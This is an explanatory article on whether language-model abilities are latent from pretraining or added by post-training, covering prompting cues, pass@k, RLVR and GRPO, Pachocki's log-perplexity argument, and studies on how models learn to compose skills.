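# Latent capabilities in large language models, and whether they are being unlocked faster than pretraining adds new ones

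## How language models gain abilities, and what makes an ability latent

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, fits the network to a very large body of text and produces the base model. All later training, from fine-tuning on examples to reinforcement learning, is called post-training. Models often have abilities that they do not show under ordinary use. These are called latent capabilities, and getting a model to show them, whether by prompting, sampling, tools or light training, is called elicitation. Language models improved a great deal at mathematics and programming between 2022 and 2026. Researchers disagree about how much of that improvement came from eliciting abilities that pretraining had already produced and how much came from new abilities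 that post-training added.

In an October 2026 experiment, Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*). The model solved 42% of the problems. When they fixed the first two tokens of every response (a period with two line breaks, then the word "Okay") and let the model write the rest, it solved 78%. They did not change the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the two tokens contain no hint about the mathematics. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%.

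The opening seems to steer the model toward one of the kinds of text it learned to imitate. After "Answer" it tends to write a short answer line, while after "Okay" it deliberates, and 97% of those responses contain phrases in which it checks its own work. Reinforcement learning had much the same effect by raising the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models then made nearly the same predictions. The cue also made responses longer, but length alone does not explain the gain, since some other openings produced responses twice as long again and scored below the model with no cue. However, Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked on Llama-3.1-8B. They also studied only reinforcement learning that starts directly from a base model, whereas many released models go through other stages first.

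Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had already found an even larger swing in a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On the same benchmark, it scored 21.2% with the prompt template from DeepSeek's R1 work, 33.0% with Qwen's own template and 61.8% with no template. They suspect that its pretraining data contained questions and answers strung together, which would make the bare question the most familiar format. Anyone who tested the model with the R1 template and then trained it could credit the training with about 40 points that the model could already gain without a template.

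### What each stage does

During pretraining the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and the training algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual score for this is log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss, which is the average prediction error per token on text that the developers kept out of training:

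L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token xₜ after seeing the ones before it. Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.15. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 3.2, which means the model was on average as unsure as if it had to pick among 3.2 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. With logarithms to base 2, the same average is 1.66 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is also the average code length needed to transmit each token using the model's predictions, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it more.

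Small differences in log-perplexity can accompany large differences in what a model can do. In an essay arguing that new abilities come mainly from pretraining, OpenAI reports a log-perplexity on its internal codebase of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to settle open problems in mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI also concedes that chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, drastically raises ability without changing log-perplexity. Log-perplexity therefore tracks progress in pretraining but misses much of the ability gained afterward.

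Pretraining is no longer a single step. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recipe with a midtraining phase and an extension to longer texts between pretraining proper and post-training. The base model in the opening case had therefore already seen machine-written reasoning traces in midtraining, and 83% of those traces begin with "Okay". The two tokens probably worked in part by eliciting what the model had learned from those traces, though Wang and colleagues found that the same cue already helped before midtraining.

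Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a smaller set of prompts with good responses. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that one such set for the OLMo 2 models had 939,104 prompts. The models then went through preference tuning, which makes the better of two responses more likely than the worse one, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

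RLVR needs no worked answers to copy, only a way of checking. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the procedure:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, eight in the paper's main comparison of algorithms.
2. An automatic checker gives an attempt 1 if its final answer is right, or if its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.
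3. The training algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that passed and lowers that of the attempts that failed.

GRPO, a common algorithm for the last step, calculates each attempt's weight by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two attempts out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to training. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces a pass in a group of eight only about 8% of the time. RLVR therefore works on problems the model already solves occasionally, unless practice on easier problems first makes it more likely to solve the hard ones.

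Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the examples are long chains of thought from the teacher, and these can contain methods that the student would never have found alone. For this reason, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, object to treating fine-tuning as mere imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Either can bring out an existing ability or help create a new one, depending on where the candidate responses come from.

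Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The model can use it to reason longer, make many attempts, or search through partial solutions and keep the promising ones.

### Pass@k and the need for a budget

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, a GPT model they had fine-tuned on public code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

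Drawing exactly k attempts per problem and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts misses every correct one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3 it is 56/120, so the estimate is 0.53. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate, here 0.2, and compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low. Averaging the proper estimate over all problems gives the benchmark score.

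A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the right attempt. With a hundred attempts per problem from Codex-S, a further fine-tuned version of Codex, unit tests found a correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt with the highest average log-probability, without using the tests, they got 44.5%. In mathematics, lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. Answers on the AIME, an American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer to a given question about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, an easier benchmark, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such questions.

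If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The results spread out quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | 256 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 1% | 63% |

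Whether the model has the ability to solve the problem in the bottom row depends on how many attempts we allow. It probably does with a million attempts, but not with 256. If we set no limit, every model has every ability, because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero. Even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues point out. For a solution of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that would take on the order of 10²⁵⁰ attempts. Calling an ability latent is therefore informative only if we state the method and the number of attempts.

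Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within finite budgets. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviors in the set more reliable, and creation if it changes the set. They acknowledge that there is no single way to measure the set. Its boundary also depends on the budget, so the same training run may count as creation at ten attempts and as elicitation at ten thousand.

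An idealized form of reinforcement learning helps explain why rare successes are hard to train on. In it, a penalty of strength β keeps the trained model close to the base model. The optimal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect answers earn 0, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exp(1/β). Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 50% therefore requires 1/β = 4.6, and raising it from one in a million to 50% requires 13.8. The second value is only three times the first, but the algorithm has to sample responses to find out which ones earn a reward. The base model needs an average of 100 samples to produce a correct answer in the first case and a million in the second.

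### Three grades of latency

The easiest abilities to bring out need only a prompt, or a fixed opening as with Olmo. The right one can be hard to find because what works depends on accidents of the training data. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a midtraining mix and retrained the model on it. With the opening "Chicken", the model trained on unedited data scored 2.4% on MATH-500, while the model trained on edited data scored 37.2%. Someone testing the second model without knowing about the edit would have no reason to try "Chicken", so failing to find a prompt that works is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

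Other abilities show up when a model gets up to k attempts at a problem. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that Yue and colleagues tested, solved 34.5% of the MATH500 problems with one attempt and 96.2% within 256. Li and Liu use "tails" for successes like these, which a model can reach but usually misses, and "basins" for behavior it produces reliably. They call a harder case "barriers". For example, a model that gets each step of a twenty-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If a checker confirmed each step before the model went on, the model would need forty tries at single steps on average. Li and Liu place this kind of success nearer to creation, because the search changes how the model arrives at its answers. The definition of elicitation given at the start allows tools and sampling, so the ability is latent under it if the checker and the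 forty tries count as part of the method and budget. Some of the disagreement over what later training adds is about cases like this.

The last grade covers abilities that appear only after training too light to have taught them. In experiments from *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text, which seems too little to encode a new skill. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. That is still a tiny fraction of the model's billions, but ten thousand parameters hold 20 kilobytes, which makes it harder to rule out that the training taught the skill. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information in a single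 example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's best performance, whereas teaching a skill from nothing to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

Such tests need experiments to validate them, but they matter because scores alone cannot show whether an ability was latent. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and both can improve with more data. An added ability is one that no elicitation within the stated budget would have drawn from the earlier model. Finding one method that brings out an ability is enough to show that it was latent, but showing that it was added requires ruling out every method the budget allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. *The Elicitation Game* states that people have elicited previously latent abilities from models in numerous cases, sometimes long after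 release.

### The size of the store and the speed of unlocking

How much latent ability exists at a given moment is a separate question from whether developers bring it out faster than new pretraining adds to it. For a fixed set of problems, one rough measure of latent ability is the gap between the share a model solves within k attempts and the share it solves in one. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, with k at 256, the gap was 62 points. After training with GRPO, the model solved 74.4% in one attempt and 97.2% within 256, which reduced the gap to 23 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from latent ability the model already had. On the harder Omni-MATH test problems, the same training raised the one-attempt score from 10.2% to 25.1%, while the 256-attempt score stayed near 69%, leaving a gap of 43 points. The measured amount of latent ability thus depends on both the problems and the number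 of attempts, and an easy benchmark can make it look as if almost none is left.

When a developer pretrains a better base model, its score with many attempts goes up. If its score with one attempt goes up by less, the gap between the two scores widens, and that gap is the store of latent ability. The store can therefore grow during a period of fast unlocking if pretraining moves even faster, and it can shrink while unlocking is slow if pretraining has stalled. Later training that adds a new ability outright can raise both scores together and leave the gap unchanged. Nobody can tell which of these has happened from rising benchmark results alone. Comparing the two speeds also requires a common unit, because progress in pretraining appears as a falling log-perplexity and unlocking as a rising test score.

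## The view that pretraining creates abilities and later steps bring them out

In an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that falling log-perplexity accounts for most of the abilities language models have gained. He says pretraining creates an AI whose abilities are hard to predict, and everything developers do afterward, from prompting to reinforcement learning, is "targeted elicitation" of those abilities. He grants that newer methods blur the line between the phases, but he thinks creating abilities can still be distinguished from eliciting them.

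In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes training reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought. In mid-2023, an internal OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him the company could scale up this training. He also writes that AI is "grown more than designed", because developers repeat a simple optimization step an enormous number of times and the results sometimes surprise them.

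His main evidence in the OpenAI essay is a set of pairings between the log-perplexity of base models and what people could do with them:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful chain of thought |
| below 0.8 | Later models | Strong cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | A recent model | Answers to open mathematical problems |

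The GPT-4 row matters most for Pachocki's view. He says GPT-4 could already use chain of thought productively, and that noticing this led OpenAI to begin training reasoning models. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results started when it upgraded to the model in the last row, at 0.76. Pachocki expects further jumps at around 0.68 to 0.70, and he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure.

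Practice at predicting text can produce abilities like these because they improve the predictions. Suppose a document contains "17 × 24 =" and the next token is "408". A model that can multiply can put nearly all its probability on the right number instead of spreading it over many, so training favors any change to the weights that gets the multiplication right. If one token in a thousand depends on this skill, raising the probability of those tokens from 1% to 90% lowers the average loss by ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. The drop from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 was 0.15, which leaves room for many skills. However, they can't be identified from the loss alone, since raising the probability of every token by less than half a percent of its value would also lower the loss by 0.0045.

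### "Let's think step by step"

The idea that pretrained models have latent abilities is older than reasoning models. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) placed "Let's think step by step" after a question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to get a final answer. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic word problems in MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K.

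The sentence contains no arithmetic, but its wording mattered. The model scored 15.5% on MultiArith when the sentence was replaced with "Abrakadabra!" and 18.8% when it was replaced with "Don't think. Just feel." The original sentence did not improve results on commonsense questions.

The model could do even better than this large jump showed. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search for prompts that found a longer version of the sentence, which scored 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues got 93.0% and 48.7% by showing the model eight worked examples.

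Yet OpenAI had already fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so it was not a base model. When Kojima and colleagues tried the same sentence on the original GPT-3, accuracy on MultiArith rose only from 3.3% to 19.0%, and eight worked examples brought it to 44.3%. Some of the ability that the sentence brought out in text-davinci-002 may therefore have come from fine-tuning. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that there was little public information about the training data, so we can't tell how much from the scores alone. Their results for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model without instruction tuning, fit Pachocki's view better, since the sentence raised its accuracy on MultiArith from 25.5% to 66.1%.

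### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A year later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the general idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that alignment, which here means training the model to be a useful assistant, then teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

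LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. People then compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. LIMA's response was as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

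The paper's best evidence is probably a smaller experiment on conversation. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model how conversation works.

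But most of the prompts asked for things like advice and short pieces of writing, and the judges chose the response they preferred. Their choices are weak evidence of whether a model can solve a hard problem with a single correct answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on benchmarks with objective scores. A handful of examples was enough to set the style of the responses, but scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising as a power law, so each doubling of the examples multiplied performance by about the same factor. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

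Other work makes a similar distinction between style and reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may not be so superficial. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) finds that a little fine-tuning on form alone taught a one-billion-parameter model how to lay out its responses, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

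The strong version of the hypothesis, that a thousand examples are enough for everything, fails for reasoning. But the abilities could still come from pretraining. Donoway and colleagues note that scores can rise with more data whether or not the ability was latent.

### Testing the argument

These strands add up to an argument with three premises:

1. Post-training uses too little data and computing power to build major abilities.
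2. It learns only from attempts that the model can already produce.
3. New kinds of ability have appeared when developers built better base models.

If all three hold, it is natural to conclude that pretraining creates the abilities and post-training brings them out.

The claim about data and computing power fits the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits current models. LIMA needed 1,000 examples, while one fine-tuning set for OLMo 2 had over 900,000 prompts. In his own account of RLSlow, Pachocki describes the discovery that reasoning training could be scaled up.

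A defender could reply that the important quantity is how much information the training supplies. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and only about 0.08 bits when 1% of attempts pass. A million attempts therefore supply at most 125 kilobytes. This limit is a good reason to doubt that a model learns many new facts from the rewards, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can build a skill from them. Computer programs have reached superhuman strength at Go from the rules, which fit on a page, and the results of games against themselves.

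The claim that a model learns only from its own attempts is close to true for reinforcement learning with a simple checker, but false for distillation and for LIMA, where people wrote the responses. Even for reinforcement learning, it holds for each training step but not necessarily for the whole run. Suppose a problem requires three skills, and the model applies each one correctly 1% of the time. If these successes are independent, it solves the problem once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never have a success to reinforce. If practice on easier problems raises each skill to 50%, the model solves the hard problem 12.5% of the time, and a group of eight attempts includes a success about two times in three. Training reinforced only attempts the model could produce at the time, yet the base model would almost never have solved the final problem. Researchers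 use pass@k to study how often this happens in real training runs.

The link between new abilities and better base models has the strongest support, and the best of it comes from controlled comparisons. Kojima and colleagues gave PaLM models of three sizes the same step-by-step sentence on GSM8K:

| PaLM size | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 2.1% | 2.4% |
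| 62 billion | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| 540 billion | 12.5% | 43.0% |

The same prompt did almost nothing for the smallest model but more than tripled the largest model's score, so the difference must come from the models themselves. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss. They argue that loss is a better predictor than size of when an ability appears, which is close to Pachocki's position.

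But this evidence shows only that certain abilities need a good base model, not that the base model already has them. If reinforcement learning built new reasoning skills, but only in models good enough to learn from it, new abilities would still show up only after a better base model arrived.

Distillation further complicates this view. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports that the leading labs were disappointed with their latest large training runs, while smaller models were beating expectations. It also relayed a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had successfully trained its large Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it private, and used it to generate data and judge outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that is correct, Sonnet may have gained abilities in later training that Opus had gained in pretraining. Pachocki's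 account would then fit the two models taken together better than it fits Sonnet alone.

### What the loss figures can support

Pachocki made his pairings after the fact, which is the most obvious problem with them. He acknowledges in the OpenAI essay that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which values. People had noticed the difficulty long before. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* pointed out that nothing obvious about the scores explained why a model at 0.80 bits per character on an older text benchmark was useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which performance stays trivial as training compute grows and then rises sharply at a point nobody knows how to predict.

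Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this into a forecasting problem, which is to predict whether the next generation of models will beat chance on a task where today's models don't. Pachocki's forecast for the 0.68 to 0.70 range is much looser. He says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm the forecast. Naming the tasks in advance, along with the loss at which models should start to solve them, would allow a much better test.

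A second problem is that nearly everything about AI models improved over the same years. More computing power, better data, new kinds of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference time would each correlate with new abilities. On OpenAI's plot, log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period in which its models learned to reason at length. The mathematics story is better evidence than the general trend, since OpenAI kept posing open problems and the results changed with one upgrade. But Pachocki doesn't say whether the post-training or the time allowed for reasoning also changed in that upgrade. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to give the same post-training to two base models with different losses, and different post-training to two copies of one base model.

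In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, though he gives no figures. This observation partly separates the effect of pretraining from that of later steps. He also says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with additional focus, but has other priorities. If some of that focus would go into post-training, a model's level in mathematics depends on more than its log-perplexity.

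*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds a purely statistical reason for caution by showing that perplexity can favor the less accurate of two models when the more accurate one is overconfident. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time has an average loss of 0.61. A model that is right 75% of the time but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 95% has a worse average loss, 0.79. This is probably a minor issue for OpenAI's figures, which Pachocki pairs with very large differences in ability, but it matters when two models have similar scores.

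Pachocki's concession that log-perplexity misses the gain from chain of thought bears most directly on the whole view. The test misses the gain because it scores predictions of existing text, without letting the model write out its reasoning first. Pachocki can fairly reply that elicitation should leave the base model's score unchanged, because bringing out an ability doesn't change the base model. But the score would also stay the same if reinforcement learning had created the ability from nothing.

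After pretraining, a model can become more useful while its perplexity gets worse. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LIMA, its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange text rose as the quality of its responses improved, and they chose the final version by hand.

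## The view that later training adds abilities the base model lacked

Other researchers accept that pretraining supplies the simple skills but argue that reinforcement learning can combine them into abilities the base model did not have in any practical sense. Their main argument is about composition, which means chaining these skills to solve a larger problem.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently and one mistake ruins the answer, the model solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves it about 35% of the time. The success rate per step less than doubled, but the success rate on the whole problem rose about 357-fold. Longer chains widen the difference:

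| Steps | 50% per step | 90% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 59% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 35% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 12% |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 4% |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this the multiplicative barrier. They define ability separately for each problem, by the probability that one attempt succeeds. A problem is in a model's "null set" if that probability is below about 2.3%, and in its "feasible set" if it is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. The lower threshold comes from the rule of three: if something never happens in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. The researchers sampled each problem 128 times, which gives 3/128, or about 2.3%. In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the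 time, so the problem is in its null set. At 70% per step, the model solves it 16.8% of the time, so the problem is in its feasible set.

To test this on skills the models had not practiced during pretraining, they built four unusual algebraic systems. One is a simplified Enigma machine whose state consists of three letters. To combine two states, the model adds the letters position by position, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The others use enciphered arithmetic, knitting instructions in which adjacent opposites cancel, and a Rubik's cube.

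The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the test problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, they could solve 22.6% afterward, with an average success rate of about 60% on those. After training, the product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

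A jump from no successes in 128 attempts to 60% is far too large to be sampling noise. But 128 failed attempts are weak evidence that an ability is absent. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. The ability in the paper's example would therefore count as latent if the test allowed 1,024 attempts. The average reward also started near zero on the single-operation training problems, so the models may have spent part of the training learning to do the operations or format the answers, and not just making half-reliable steps more reliable.

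### Learning to link the steps

In several other experiments, practicing single steps was not enough for a model to succeed on long problems, which implies that success depends on more than how well the model does each step in isolation. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to perform operations on data structures such as lists and trees. A single-step problem might ask it to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. A composed problem might follow that insertion with two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which leaves [2, 5, 4, 3].

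They trained one copy of the model on single steps and another on composed problems, for the same number of training steps. Training on composed problems helped with both kinds. Training on single steps often helped with single steps but did little for composed problems. The gap was widest on problems where the model had to work through separate branches and merge the results. Every version of the model was close to perfect on the single steps of these problems, but the copy trained on single steps fell to nearly zero on the composed problems as they got longer. A small test on tool use, in which the model had to make several function calls to satisfy one request, showed the same pattern.

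He and colleagues explain this by a difference in inputs. Each step in a chain works on the results of earlier steps, and single-step practice may rarely include inputs like that. They prove that even when practice matches those inputs perfectly, the failure rate on a chain can be as high as the error rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. An error rate of 1% could therefore mean failure on 30% of thirty-step problems, and the failure rate can be higher still when practice matches the inputs poorly.

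*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on isolated skills above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed when a solution needed both.

Training models to combine skills does seem to work. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of made-up functions that transform strings of text. They report that reinforcement learning on the individual functions did not teach the model to apply one function to the output of another, while reinforcement learning on simple combinations did. The model could then handle longer chains than any it had trained on, and it could combine skills in a different task if it already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. *Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea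 to existing training problems by joining them into pairs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

These results are in some tension with those of Wang, Li and colleagues, whose models improved on long problems after training only on single operations. The choice of task may explain part of the difference. Combining two Enigma states always gives another Enigma state, so the intermediate results look like the inputs the model was trained on, whereas a tree grows and changes shape with every insertion.

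Defenders of the first view can reply that all of this is still sharpening, meaning that training makes the model more reliable at things it could already do. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) provide the best support for that reply in *Select and Improve*. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in a small number system with scrambled labels. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They fine-tuned one version of the model to reason forward from the start, another to reason backward from the result, and a third to do both.

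All three versions scored about 80% on short problems. The researchers then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The version that knew both methods learned when to use each and reached at least 95%. The forward-only version leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, and neither learned the method it lacked. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning largely refines patterns from earlier training. But the methods in their experiment came from 2,048 fine-tuning examples, and fine-tuning is part of post-training. The result shows a limit on what reinforcement learning can do, but it doesn't show that everything comes from pretraining.

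The reply is right that going from 50% to 90% on a step the model already knows is sharpening by any reasonable definition, but it doesn't follow that the ability to solve the whole problem was latent. On a thirty-step problem, the same sharpening takes the model from about one success in a billion attempts to about one in 24. However many attempts we allow, some chain of steps is long enough that the base model will almost never complete it in that many attempts and the trained model often will. By the definition used so far, training added the ability to complete that chain, even though none of its steps is new. The exception, as with the twenty-step task earlier, is when the agreed method includes a checker for each step.

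Wang, Li and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, describing RLVR as amplifying individual steps but creating the ability to solve whole problems. The reply that RLVR only sharpens existing abilities is weakest for the branching problems, where the single steps were already close to perfect and the missing skill was linking them. A defender could still argue that the base model could link steps on short problems, since reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. That is probably true, but it means the base model supplied the component skills and not the finished ability.

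### When "latent" excludes nothing

If there is no limit on attempts, even random typing counts as having every ability. The claim that pretraining creates all abilities would then be true of any model, and it could not explain why GPT-4 succeeded at tasks that GPT-3.5 failed, because both would have had every ability from the beginning.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a measure called Cover@τ to address the lucky guesses that raise pass@k when answers are numbers. It counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Blind guessing on AIME scores well on pass@k with 1,024 attempts, although each guess has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. With τ set at even 5%, blind guessing would almost certainly get no credit.

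A comparison with human learning makes the same objection more intuitive. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess could in principle play every move a grandmaster would, since those moves are all legal. If each position offers 30 legal moves and the beginner picks at random, the chance of matching a grandmaster for 40 moves is about one in 10⁵⁹. Few people would say that the beginner already has a latent ability to play like a grandmaster and that years of practice only elicit it.

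Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, make the comparison with chess more specific. They argue that reinforcement learning can do something similar to what psychologists have long studied in skilled players, who group several pieces or moves into a single chunk. They taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time, then gave it circuits too large to finish this way within the length limit. During reinforcement learning, the model began to merge several removals into one valid step. Within 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 circuits in the easiest oversized group and 4 of 40 in the hardest. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any of them even in 1,024 attempts. It also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, a shortcut that was not in any demonstration or required by any training problem.

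The chess comparison makes the second view look slightly stronger than it is. A base model has been trained on far more than the rules, since its pretraining text includes huge numbers of worked solutions. It is closer to someone who has read a library of chess books but never played a game. That person would still have to practice, but might improve much faster than an ordinary beginner.

Proponents of the first view reply by limiting the number of attempts, and this succeeds because it lets the word "latent" distinguish between real cases again. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has the ability under any reasonable limit, while the random chess player would need more attempts than anyone could run.

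But once researchers accept a budget, the first view is no longer true by definition for every ability. They have to check it one ability at a time, and some abilities will turn out to be added. The OpenAI essay, which refers to eliciting a model's "latent capabilities", doesn't state a budget. A test of a few thousand attempts can show that an ability is out of reach at roughly that budget, but not at a much larger one. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) calculates that a model with no successes in 8,192 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 3.7 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would succeed more than 300 times in a million attempts.

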